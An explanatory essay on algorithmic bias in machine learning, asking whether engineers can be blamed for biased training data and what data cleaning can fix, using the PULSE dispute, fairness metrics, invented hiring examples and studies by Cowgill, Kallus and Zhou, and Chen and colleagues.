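# Whether engineers can be blamed for biased training data, and what data cleaning can and cannot fix

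## The charge against engineers and the terms needed to judge it

Algorithmic bias is the unfair treatment of a group of people by a computer system that makes or guides decisions, such as those about hiring, lending or policing. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program works out the rules for a decision from training data, the recorded examples of past cases, instead of following rules that people wrote. When a system turns out to favour men over women, or white people over Black people, people often say that its engineers should have cleaned the data. This response is sometimes reasonable, but it assumes that the bias came from the data and that cleaning would have removed it. Even if both are true, it may still be unclear whether the engineers are to blame.

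### The Obama picture

In June 2020 two well-known researchers argued about where such bias comes from. A team at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. When a Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced a picture of a white man. Blurred pictures of Lucy Liu and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). Synced (2020) reported that Brad Wyble of Penn State University tweeted that the Obama picture showed the dangers of bias in AI, and that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to him.

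"ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote. He said PULSE made everyone look white because its underlying network had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and that if the same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred him to a tutorial of hers. Khari Johnson, who covered the dispute for VentureBeat that week, summarized its message as the view that fairness is also about society, which engineers cannot shy away from.

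Andrey Kurenkov collected the tweets for The Gradient later in 2020. Read in order, they show that the two disagreed less than the tone suggests. LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause of bias. He listed five causes: the data, the features designers choose, the model's architecture, the training objective, and deployment. He did hold that data was now the main one, since modern networks learn their own features, and that it was clearly the cause in PULSE. Critics doubted that data and algorithm could be separated so neatly. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised the average error, and that more people might look Black if it minimised the median error.

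LeCun also said the people who should worry about bias were "not so much ML researchers but ML engineers", because bias does more damage in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Several people objected that engineers get their methods from researchers.

He seems to have been mostly right about PULSE itself. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) added a section on bias to *PULSE* after the row. The program does no learning of its own. It searches the output of StyleGAN, a face generator built at NVIDIA, for a sharp face that shrinks down to the blurred one. Many faces do, and PULSE returns one of them, so the fault could lie in the search or in the generator. The team varied the region that PULSE searched and restarted the search from many random points, and neither seemed to matter. They also checked whether PULSE failed more often on some groups. It found a match for 79.2% of Black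 faces, the lowest rate, but the next lowest was 83.4% for white faces, which does not fit a bias toward white faces. That left StyleGAN, and they cite an outside analysis in which 72.6% of its generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black.

The Verge reported that the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same generator just by starting the search from different random points. This is hard to reconcile with the team's own result, and suggests that the search may contribute some of the bias. Menon and colleagues did not retrain the generator on other faces, which would have tested LeCun's claim directly.

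### Where the bias is, and who answers for it

Even if LeCun was entirely right that the bias in PULSE was in the photographs, it would not follow that anyone in particular had done wrong. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025) makes this point in *Fuck the Algorithm*, which begins from the same dispute. Stinson treats the location of a bias and the responsibility for it as separate questions, and argues that an answer to one tells you little about the other. People can gather a biased dataset without acting irresponsibly, and a model can be unfair even if its programmers had pure intentions.

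The Duke team behind PULSE used a ready-made generator, StyleGAN, which researchers at NVIDIA had trained on photographs they compiled. Someone else published the easy-to-use online demo that made the problem visible. Saying "It was the data" therefore locates the problem in a dataset the Duke team never assembled. But the team did choose how to test PULSE. They used CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that is almost 90% white, and acknowledged in their documentation that bias can go unnoticed in a field with that benchmark. This could be read as an excuse, since everybody in the field used it, but Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that not testing on people of colour was astounding.

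The question of blame can also arise when the data contain no mistakes to fix. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough. The classes at the end of the alphabet started last, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks. Surname here was a proxy, a feature that reveals a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which people should not be disadvantaged) without naming it. Stinson calculates from US census figures that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname starting with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. The surnames were correct, so cleaning the data would not have helped. The bias came from a harmless-looking rule and the way the boards used it. Whether they should have foreseen the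 problem is harder to say. Stinson places the case in a grey area on the edge of negligence, which she distinguishes from recklessness, the knowing creation of an unreasonable risk.

Her earlier paper *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) warns that talking only about biased data and biased people suggests that clean data and good intentions would be enough.

### Learning from past hiring

The discussion below uses the example of an invented company that has records of 1,000 applicants, 600 men and 400 women. It hired 300 of the men and 100 of the women. Each record lists features of the applicant, such as qualifications and years of experience, and the applicant's sex, which is the protected attribute here. Each record also has a label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, which here is either "hired" or "not hired".

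The company wants a model to sort its next batch of applicants. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sets out the usual procedure. A learning algorithm takes the pairs of features and labels and adjusts a formula that turns features into a score until the scores are as close as possible to the labels. The best possible score for an applicant is the share of past applicants with the same features whom the company hired. Real data never contain enough examples of every combination of features, so the algorithm has to approximate that share. The company then picks a cut-off and accepts everyone who scores above it.

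The crudest version of the model would use sex as its only feature. It would score every man 0.50 and every woman 0.25, because the company hired those shares of men and women. No one programmed the model to score women lower, or checked whether the company's past hiring decisions were good. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, make the more general claim that practically all learning algorithms produce models that partly mirror the statistics of the historical data.

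### Two meanings of "biased"

Whether that crude model is biased depends on the standard. Fazelpour and Danks write that bias, at its most neutral, is systematic deviation from some norm, and different norms give different kinds of bias. In the statistical sense, the norm is a fact about a population or a dataset. In an example from Stinson, if the average height is 210 cm in a sample and 170 cm in the population, the sample is biased by 40 cm, but nobody has been wronged. In the moral sense, the norm is fair treatment, and bias means unfair disadvantage.

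The crude model has no statistical bias relative to the company's records, because its scores match the hiring rates exactly. But if the company had been passing over good female candidates, the model is morally biased because it reproduces those rates accurately. Engineers who raise the women's scores to make up for past unfairness deliberately introduce a statistical bias, and Fazelpour and Danks observe that the standard methods of reducing unfairness do the same.

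"The data were biased" can mean two different things. The records may misdescribe what the company did, for example because somebody lost half the women's files, in which case repairing the error helps. Or the records may be accurate and the hiring unfair, in which case there is no error to find, and someone has to decide what the records should have looked like. Even a perfectly representative sample can produce a biased system. The Verge gives the example of a face dataset that matches the population of the United Kingdom. It would be mostly white, and a system trained on it would do better on white faces.

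### Two gaps, and why the records supply only one

The company hired 300 of 600 men, which is 50%, and 100 of 400 women, which is 25%. The statistical parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of favourable decisions, so here it is 25 percentage points. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision and A for the group, it is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

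Anyone can calculate this gap from the records, and later from the model's decisions. To close it with the same 400 jobs, the company would have had to hire 40% of each group, or 240 men and 160 women. Some writers prefer the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.5 here, well below the 0.8 that people associate with the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law.

A gap of 25 points is a reason to look harder, but neither the gap nor closing it is enough to establish whether the decisions are fair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to parity as a standard. First, a company could satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women carelessly, so long as the percentages matched. *Classification* adds that the carelessly chosen group would then perform worse, and its poor track record would look like evidence against it. Second,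 if the groups really do differ in the outcome of interest, parity rules out even a perfect predictor.

What Hardt and colleagues propose instead is equal opportunity. Here one looks only at people whose true label is favourable, which for a job means the people who would do it well, and asks whether they get the same chance whatever their group. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in the share of favourable decisions among those people:

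P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman),

where Y = 1 means that the person would in fact do the job well.

The hiring records show whom the company hired, not Y, and the company may have chosen badly. To see how much this difference matters, we can assume that everyone the company hired could do the job, then try different guesses about how many applicants could.

| Able men | Able women | Able men hired | Able women hired | Equal opportunity gap |
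|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 100% | 50% | 50 points, against women |
| 300 | 100 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 400 | 100 | 75% | 100% | 25 points, against men |

Every row fits the same records. The parity gap is always 25 points, while the opportunity gap ranges from severe to zero to reversed. In the middle row, the same decisions have a parity gap but no opportunity gap, and no calculation can settle which measure matters more. Fazelpour and Danks say that somebody has to make a value judgment in such conflicts.

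Treating "hired" as the true label gives a worthless answer, because everyone with that label was by definition hired. The company's past decisions therefore score 100% for both sexes, and the gap is zero however unfair the hiring was. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would also pass.

The company can only partly find out who was able. It can look at how its 400 employees turned out, but it never saw the 300 men and 300 women it rejected do the work. This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Even the outcomes the company does have may come from managers' ratings. In their survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) report that measurement errors in hiring data vary between groups and are most serious in labels related to employability, where they reflect biased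 human ratings. Biased decisions early in recruitment also cause later samples to misrepresent some groups.

### Where engineers can step in

Mitigation is any step meant to reduce bias, and data cleaning is only one kind. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts the methods by when engineers apply them. Engineers can change the data before training, which is data cleaning in the broad sense: repairing, deleting, resampling or filtering examples, or reweighting them so that some count more than others. They can change the training process, for example by making the algorithm keep a fairness gap small while it fits the labels. Or they can adjust the finished model's output without changing the model.

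Hardt and colleagues describe an output method that gives each group its own cut-off, chosen so that the same share of able people gets through in each. It needs no retraining, which is attractive to engineers who bought or inherited a model, and it means that "the data could not be cleaned" is not yet a full defence. But engineers need examples with known outcomes to choose the cut-offs, and the invented company has none for the 600 people it rejected. Its engineers could close the parity gap immediately, but they would still be guessing about the difference between groups in the share of able people accepted.

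## Finding out whether the data, the model or the engineers caused the bias

LeCun and Gebru were arguing about one existing program, and neither reran it with different data or engineers. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) came closer to a proper test by giving about 400 machine-learning engineers the same job, varying the training data at random, and measuring how biased the resulting programs were.

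### An experiment on 400 engineers

The engineers had to predict people's maths test scores from the sort of biographical details that appear on a job application. Each engineer built a model and applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, making 8.2 million predictions in all. The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes test scores for a representative sample of adults, so the experimenters could check every prediction against a real result. The invented hiring company can't do this for the applicants it rejected.

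About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the job as graded homework. Half of them had less than eight months' work experience. The others were freelancers from an online platform, typically with about three years' experience.

The experimenters divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- The control group got skewed data. In the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua registered in 2019, this was a "dataset of convenience", in which the choice of people followed stereotypes about who is good at maths, to the disadvantage of women.
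- Another group got data with no such sampling problem.
- A third group got the skewed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group got the skewed data, the reminder, and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The experimenters also varied the rewards within each group. Some students needed a higher accuracy than others to pass the assignment, and some could earn more extra credit. The experimenters scored everyone on the same representative population, whatever data each student had started with.

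"Bias" here has its statistical meaning, a systematic error in the predictions. The team also tested each program on pairs of candidates who differed only in gender, to see whether the predicted score changed.

### Mostly the data, partly the effort

Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with representative data built less biased programs, as LeCun would have expected. But a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers with good data worked more hours and responded more to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues suggest they did so because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

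The experimenters assigned the data and the rewards at random, but not the hours worked, so the one-third figure depends on how they separated the two effects. Still, the figure suggests that "biased data or biased programmers?" is a slightly wrong question. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a report on a seminar by Cowgill, attributes more of the bias to data but some to programmers too, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. On this account, the programmers' share depends a lot on how hard they worked.

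How biased the code was doesn't seem to have depended much on who wrote it. The team found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on an implicit-bias test wrote less biased code. (The test is meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between gender and careers.) VentureBeat had to correct an article and headline that seem to have said white men were the worst at reducing bias. The result is more convincing for women, who made up 29% of the engineers, or nearly 120 people, than for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5%. That is roughly 20 people, or five in each experimental group, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

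Gender did matter in one way. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions helped less than averaging a man's with a woman's. The reason is a standard piece of statistics. If two programs have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between those errors is ρ, then the variance of the averaged error is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging halves the variance when errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) but does not reduce it when they are identical (ρ = 1). A mixed team may therefore produce better predictions even if no one on it is less biased than anyone else.

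### Why reminders and advice did so little

The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, the scatter of the predictions, and not by reducing bias. The two are separate parts of the average squared error:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a group of programs underrates women by 5 points on average, with a variance of 100. Their average squared error is 5² + 100 = 125. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and the variance falls to 64, the error drops to 89, but the programs still underrate women by 5 points on average. A company that judged its bias training by overall accuracy would conclude that the training had worked and miss that the bias was unchanged.

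The technical advice helped engineers who understood it to reduce bias. Most did not follow it, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their 2019 plan that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly.

The experiment doesn't show that understanding the advice reduced the bias. The experimenters could randomize only who received the paper, so the engineers who understood it may have been better engineers already, and they might have built less biased programs without the advice.

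The four-page workshop summary gives no effect sizes beyond the one-third and refers readers to a longer paper. Cowgill and colleagues' 44-page manuscript dates from June 2020, some months before the summary, so it is not a later, more polished version. Cowgill's CV of May 2026 still lists the study only as a conference paper. "Mostly caused by biased data" is therefore best read as a ranking of causes from one experiment with mostly inexperienced engineers, not as a percentage that applies to other projects.

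### What the experiment leaves open

Even the ranking of causes depends on the set-up, because the experimenters chose how skewed the bad data would be. If they had made the data only slightly unrepresentative, differences between engineers would have explained more of the remaining bias. The same might have happened if they had recruited a wider range of engineers. An experiment like this can show that data matter a great deal, but it can't establish a fixed split between data and people.

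More importantly, the experimenters assigned the data at random. This makes the comparison clean, but it also means the study can't be used to clear engineers who choose their own data. At work, an engineer may have picked a skewed dataset because it was free and already on the server. The bias would still come from the data, but the engineer would have chosen to use it.

Some developers know they are choosing biased data. A bioinformatics developer interviewed for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* said, "We're definitely using biased data sets", and explained that developers were using what they could get. The experiment cannot show whether that is a good excuse.

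The experiment also covers only one way for data to go wrong. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson imagines an engineer who wants to predict from people's ages whether they are good with computers, and whose data indicate that old people are not. This could happen in three ways. She might have collected the data at a library when teenagers were teaching care home residents to use social media, so her sample had many unusually skilled young people and unusually unskilled old ones. The person labelling the examples might have been prejudiced and marked competent old people as incompetent. Or the sample and the labels might both be fine, and old people might really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because society has given them fewer chances to learn.

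Cowgill and colleagues tested the library case. They could give one group better data because better data existed. If the pattern is in the world itself, there may be no unbiased data to give.

### Bias without faulty data

Stinson points out that "fixing the dataset" behind the Toronto school boards' alphabetical class lists would have meant forcing new surnames on people. A university maths exam she once supervised works almost like a control experiment. Her hall was for students at the end of the alphabet. About 80 of them had surnames beginning with Z, and all but one of those were Asian. The sorting was as lopsided as in Toronto, but the hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as every other hall, so nobody was disadvantaged.

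Both cases had the same rule and the same link between surname and ethnicity, but Toronto also had a shortage of teachers. The bias required both the rule and the shortage. Alphabetical order would have been harmless if there had been enough teachers. With a random order, some children would still have lost two weeks of school because of the shortage, but they would not have been mostly Chinese-Canadian.

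Design choices inside a model can have a similar effect. Johnson uses the example of k-nearest neighbours, one of the simplest learning methods. To judge a new case, the program finds the k most similar past cases and picks the most common outcome among them. Suppose that 8 of the invented company's 1,000 past applicants had completed an unusual apprenticeship. All 8 were women, and the company hired them all, but it rejected applicants with otherwise similar records who had no apprenticeship. Another woman with that apprenticeship then applies. If k is 5, her nearest neighbours are all former apprentices, and the program accepts her. If k is 25, her nearest neighbours are the 8 former apprentices and 17 rejected applicants, so the program rejects her.

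The data did not change between the two runs. An engineer could have a good reason for choosing 25, since a larger vote is less sensitive to odd individual cases. If the next 1,000 applicants include 8 such women and the program gets every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points, which most people would not question.

Sara Hooker, in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that ordinary design choices in machine learning can make a model less accurate for groups with few examples in the data. One is how long to train, since a network tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, and stopping early can leave it worse at the rare ones. Another is differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much any one person's record can influence the model, usually by adding noise. The noise may obscure a small group's pattern because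 fewer records repeat it. Hooker makes the same argument about compression, in which engineers delete or round off many of a network's numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The loss of accuracy can fall mostly on rare groups while overall accuracy hardly changes. Sometimes a model even links a group and an attribute more strongly than its training data do, which researchers call bias amplification.

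Someone on LeCun's side could answer that this is still a data problem. Rare groups suffer because they are rare in the data, so the remedy is to collect more examples of them. Hooker replies that this is harder than it sounds, because real data are messy and engineers can't always foresee which features will cause trouble. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later article on AI ethics, summarises her argument: to fix the data, engineers must know in advance which sensitive attributes matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. In the apprenticeship example, they would have had to think of checking former apprentices.

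Both sides can be right about the same model. Here are some invented error rates for a rare group, with and without extra examples and with and without compression:

| | Full model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples of the group | 12% | 20% |
| Many examples of the group | 10% | 11% |

The engineers' model has an error rate of 20% when it is compressed and trained on few examples. Collecting more examples and undoing the compression would lower the rate to 10%. If the engineers collect more examples first, the error falls by 9 points, and undoing the compression then removes only 1 more. If they undo the compression first, the error falls by 8 points, and the extra examples remove only 2 more. The data therefore account for either 9 points or 2, depending on the order, and neither figure is the true share. Either change alone would remove at least 8 of the 10 points, so the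 engineers can ask which one costs less.

### Testing for three sources of bias

It helps to list the possible sources of bias before running tests like these. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early list, for bias in the moral sense, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which Stinson summarises.

Preexisting bias comes from society or from the system's designers, who may be unaware of it, and it is usually older than the system. It can enter a system without training data. Johnson mentions a program for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Its makers wrote it after studying how the staff chose applicants. A 1988 inquiry found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names.

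Technical bias comes from a system's technical design. Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples include a screen too small to show all the options, a badly used random-number generator, and a crude formula for an ambiguous concept. Stinson calls this category a hodge-podge, and the effects Hooker describes fit into it reasonably well.

Emergent bias appears only when people use the system, often long after its designers have finished it. The users' needs or abilities may differ from what the designers expected, as when people who can't read use a system with written instructions.

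Each source suggests an experiment, in which engineers change one thing and leave the rest alone:

| Source | Hold fixed | Change | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | Design and use | Retrain on a better sample or on fresh labels | The gap between groups shrinks |
| Technical | Data and use | Model size, training time, compression or privacy settings | The gap moves by more than it does between identical runs |
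| Emergent | The finished model | The people or the setting it meets | The gap is the same on old test cases but different on new ones |

To test for preexisting bias, the invented company could take 200 old applications, remove names and sex, and ask new assessors to decide whom they would hire. Its engineers would train the same kind of model twice on those applications, once with the old decisions as labels and once with the new ones, and compare the statistical parity gaps. A much smaller gap with the new labels would suggest that the old decisions were biased. An unchanged gap would be less informative, because the old decisions might have been fair, or the new assessors might share the old ones' prejudices or guess an applicant's sex from a women's college or a break in employment. This test also misses bias that designers write into the rules, as at St George's. To look for bias introduced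 by designers, the company could give the same data to several independent teams and see how much their models differ.

To test for technical bias, the engineers would keep all 1,000 records and vary one setting at a time. They first need a baseline, because training many kinds of model involves some randomness, so the gap may change even when the engineers change nothing. If five identical runs give gaps of between 23 and 27 points, a gap of 26 in a run with compression is little evidence that compression had an effect, while a gap of 35 is worth investigating. They should also check small groups separately, because a change in the results for eight former apprentices might barely alter the overall gap between men and women.

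To test for emergent bias, engineers need a frozen copy of the model and a fixed set of old test cases. Suppose the company starts recruiting parents who are returning to work, most of them women, and the model treats years away from work as a lack of ability. If its answers on the old cases are the same as at launch but the gap between men and women is wider among the new applicants, the change must be in the applicants rather than the model. The engineers should also compare the model's scores with the final decisions, since recruiters might accept low scores for women and overrule them for men.

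More than one test can come back positive. Stinson gives the example of Street Bump, an app that detected bumps as people drove and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. It was supposed to make repairs fairer, but richer neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so sent more reports. She finds it hard to say which of the three kinds of bias this was. Giving phones to drivers in poorer areas would help, which points to inequality that existed before the app. Adjusting the number of reports for the number of phones would also help, which points to the design. In a city where everyone had a phone, the problem might never have come up, which points to the setting. This helps whoever has to repair the system, because they can start with any of the three.

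All three tests can miss bias in the choice of problem, because they don't test the system's purpose. Stinson adds this choice to the list of places where bias can get in. Her example is a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained a model to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. Its labels recorded who had been convicted, so any prejudice in policing and the courts became part of what the model was trained to predict. The invented company has a milder version of this problem, because its labels record whom it hired rather than who would do the job well. An engineer could spend months varying the sample, the model's settings and the context in which it is used without finding that mistake, which a manager may have made.

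## Deciding whether less biased data could have been obtained

Suppose the tests point to the data. The engineers may answer that they had nothing better, much as the bioinformatics developer said that developers were using what they could get. Written out, the defence is a short argument:

1. People are to blame for a choice only if they could have done otherwise.
2. Sometimes every available record comes from an unfair practice.
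3. So in those cases, engineers who use biased data are not at fault.

The first premise is close to common sense, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The second premise is only about records, while "otherwise" covers everything the engineers might have done instead, including predicting something else or building nothing.

The second premise also depends on what "available" means. Data can be unavailable because nobody could ever collect them, because collecting them would take two years and a large budget, or because the team doesn't already have them. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers tend to "go where the data is" and adapt their questions to fit, focusing more on which datasets they can get than on which would suit the task. If "available" only means "already in hand", the premise is often true but does very little to excuse the engineers.

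### Five ways to have no better data

Someone who says that only biased data exist could be describing any of these situations:

- The records are accurate, but they describe an unequal society. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of parole decisions. An engineer can drop ethnic origin from the data, but the number of previous offences also reflects past policing and plea bargaining. This can leave a choice to "either remove all data or keep biased data".
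- The labels record prejudiced decisions, as the invented company's would if its recruiters had underrated women.
- The labels are selective, like the company's, which has no outcomes for the 600 people it rejected.
- A group is very small or missing. The company had only eight former apprentices. The problem can also feed on itself: NIST notes that non-native English speakers are less likely to use voice assistants, so data from the most frequent users will under-represent them.
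- The protected attribute is missing. If the company had never recorded sex, its engineers could not calculate either fairness gap.

Selective labels make the best case for the engineers, because here even perfect record-keeping would not have helped.

### Two companies with the same records

Suppose the company has followed up its employees and found that 80 of the 100 women it hired did well. (The earlier table of guesses assumed that all of them could do the job.)

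In one hypothetical version of this company, 120 of the 300 rejected women would have done well, so 200 of the 400 female applicants (50%) were able. In another, only 20 of the rejected women would have done well, so 100 of the 400 (25%) were able. The first version turned away 60% of its able female applicants, and the second turned away 20%.

Both companies have the same files, so a cleaning procedure that uses only those files gives both the same cleaned dataset. If that dataset implies a share of able women, the share is wrong for at least one company. This is true of deleting, reweighting and any other procedure, unless somebody adds outside information.

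The size of the uncertainty is easy to calculate. The company hired 25% of the women, and 80% of those did well. If q is the unknown share of rejected women who would have done well, then

share of able women = 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × q = 0.20 + 0.75q.

Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer is between 20% and 95%. Data on ten times as many applicants would not narrow that range if the recruiters kept choosing the same way.

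Kusner and Loftus describe a similar problem with identifying causes. In their example, a dataset about work visas could look the same whether or not an applicant's religion affected the decision. They recommend using experiments and expert knowledge, because the data alone generally can't show which causal explanation is right.

The company could also run an experiment by hiring 30 of the rejected women, chosen at random, for a trial period. About 12 should do well in the first version of the company and about 2 in the second, a difference that chance is unlikely to obscure. So the company could in principle get better data, but an engineer can only propose the trial, and a manager has to offer the jobs. The experiment would be much harder to justify in other fields, such as bail, where it would mean releasing defendants whom a judge had decided to detain.

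A cheaper approach is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with using it on judges' pre-trial decisions. Suppose two recruiters each saw 200 of the women, assigned at random. The lenient one hired 65, of whom 50 did well, and the strict one hired 35, of whom 30 did well. At least 50 of the lenient recruiter's 200 women were therefore able, and because of the random assignment, the same should be roughly true of the strict recruiter's 200. That raises the lowest possible rate from 20% to 25%. The lenient recruiter also made 15 bad hires, so at most 185 of those 200 women were able, and the highest possible rate falls from 95% to 92.5%. The range is narrower, but both versions of the company are still possible.

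### Why a fairness adjustment can fail

An engineer who accepts all this might still hope to make the model fair by using the method of Hardt and colleagues to give men and women separate cut-offs. Kallus and Zhou studied what happens when engineers do this with data that past decisions have censored. They list several fields with this problem, including lending, where lenders learn about repayment only from people they lent to, and child welfare, where agencies train their tools on cases that caseworkers chose to investigate.

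Suppose the company's engineers choose cut-offs so that 75% of able men and 75% of able women in the employee records score above them. Here is what might happen among all applicants in the first version of the company, with invented figures for the people it rejected:

| | Able and hired, above the cut-off | Able and rejected, above the cut-off | All able applicants above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
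| Men | 180 of 240 (75%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Women | 60 of 80 (75%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

The equal opportunity gap is zero in the employee records but 28 points among applicants. The recruiters had hired men with middling qualifications but demanded excellent ones from women. The able women in the records therefore have better qualifications than able women in general, and a cut-off that suits them is too high for other able women.

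Kallus and Zhou call this pattern "disparate benefit of the doubt", and they have a formula for the damage. For each group, take the share of able people who fall below the cut-off in the records, and subtract the share who fall below it in the whole population. Call the result Δ. Once engineers have equalised the groups in the records, the gap that remains is

Δ(men) − Δ(women) = (0.25 − 0.30) − (0.25 − 0.58) = 0.28.

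Censoring doesn't always leave unfairness behind. If past selection had shifted both groups equally, the two terms would cancel and no gap would remain. Kallus and Zhou prove that unfairness remains, and harms the same group as before, if able members of that group score higher in the records than in the population while able members of the other group score lower. They concede that this condition may be too strong in practice, since a sensible lender picks people with high scores from every group. But the result also holds if the shift is merely larger for the disadvantaged group across the relevant range of cut-offs. In their simulated loan data, this weaker condition held for every adjusted model that approved between 58% and 95% of the creditworthy people in the records.

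They also tried the idea on records from stop, question and frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. For the city as a whole, they estimated that it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

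These are estimates for a hypothetical policy. Nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers, so Kallus and Zhou had to assume that the stops differed from the city only in their mix of precincts and races. The true disparities could be larger or smaller.

They got the city-wide figures by reweighting, which can also serve as a remedy. Each record counts for more if people like that were unlikely to get into the data. Suppose 160 of the company's female applicants had a professional certificate and 240 did not:

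| | Applied | Hired | Did well | Weight | Estimated able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 160 | 80 | 76 | 160 / 80 = 2 | 152 |
| No certificate | 240 | 20 | 4 | 240 / 20 = 12 | 48 |

The estimate is 200 able women out of 400, or 50%, which is correct for the first version of the company. The second version has the same files, so its estimate would also be 50%, but the true figure there is 25%.

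The method assumes that hired and rejected applicants with the same recorded features are equally able. Kallus and Zhou find this appropriate for their examples, because decision-makers see people's characteristics and not their future outcomes. It seems optimistic for hiring, because recruiters interview people and some of what they notice never gets into the file. If their impressions are accurate, the rejected women are less able than their files suggest. If the impressions are mostly prejudice, the reweighted estimate may be about right. The company can't tell from its records which is the case.

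Reweighting also needs information about the people who were left out. The company has this information because it kept the rejected applications. Police records contain nothing about people the police did not stop, so Kallus and Zhou had to use census data.

### What more data would fix

In other situations, engineers can get better data by collecting more. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to judge whether this is worth doing. They start from a model that makes more mistakes about one group than another, and split each group's error into three parts:

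- Variance is error that comes from the particular sample the model happened to learn from. More examples reduce it.
- Noise is error that remains because the recorded features don't determine the outcome. New features can reduce it, but more examples can't.
- Bias, in a narrow technical sense, is error that remains because the chosen type of model can't fit the true pattern. A more flexible model can reduce it.

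The difference between two groups is then the sum of the differences in each part. In an invented example, with error rates in percentage points:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Women | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Enough extra examples could remove up to 6 of the 9 points here. Another 2 points come from noise. Chen and colleagues prove that, without new information, no model can remove a difference in noise unless it makes some other part of the error worse. An engineer who equalizes the error rates anyway may do so by making worse predictions about men.

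Noise and bias are hard to measure separately in practice. It is easier to train the model on increasingly large parts of the existing data, plot each group's error against the amount of data, and extend the curves. Chen and colleagues did this with 32,561 census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples reduced the gap between men and women in the false negative rate (the share of high earners the model missed) by 40%. But the curves levelled off, and they estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and about 8 in false positives.

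Comparing the model's errors within smaller groups suggested what information the data lacked. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suspect that "manager" is too coarse a category and that more detailed job descriptions would help. If they are right, the engineers would need to add a variable for each person, because collecting the same data on more people would do little.

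The smallest group does not always fare worst. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, even though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%.

This undermines the second premise for small groups, since a team can estimate in an afternoon whether more examples would help. But it does not correct labels that reflect historical bias, and Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they did not try to. If the invented company added 10,000 more decisions by the same recruiters, its model would learn their preferences more precisely.

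### When the better label is already on file

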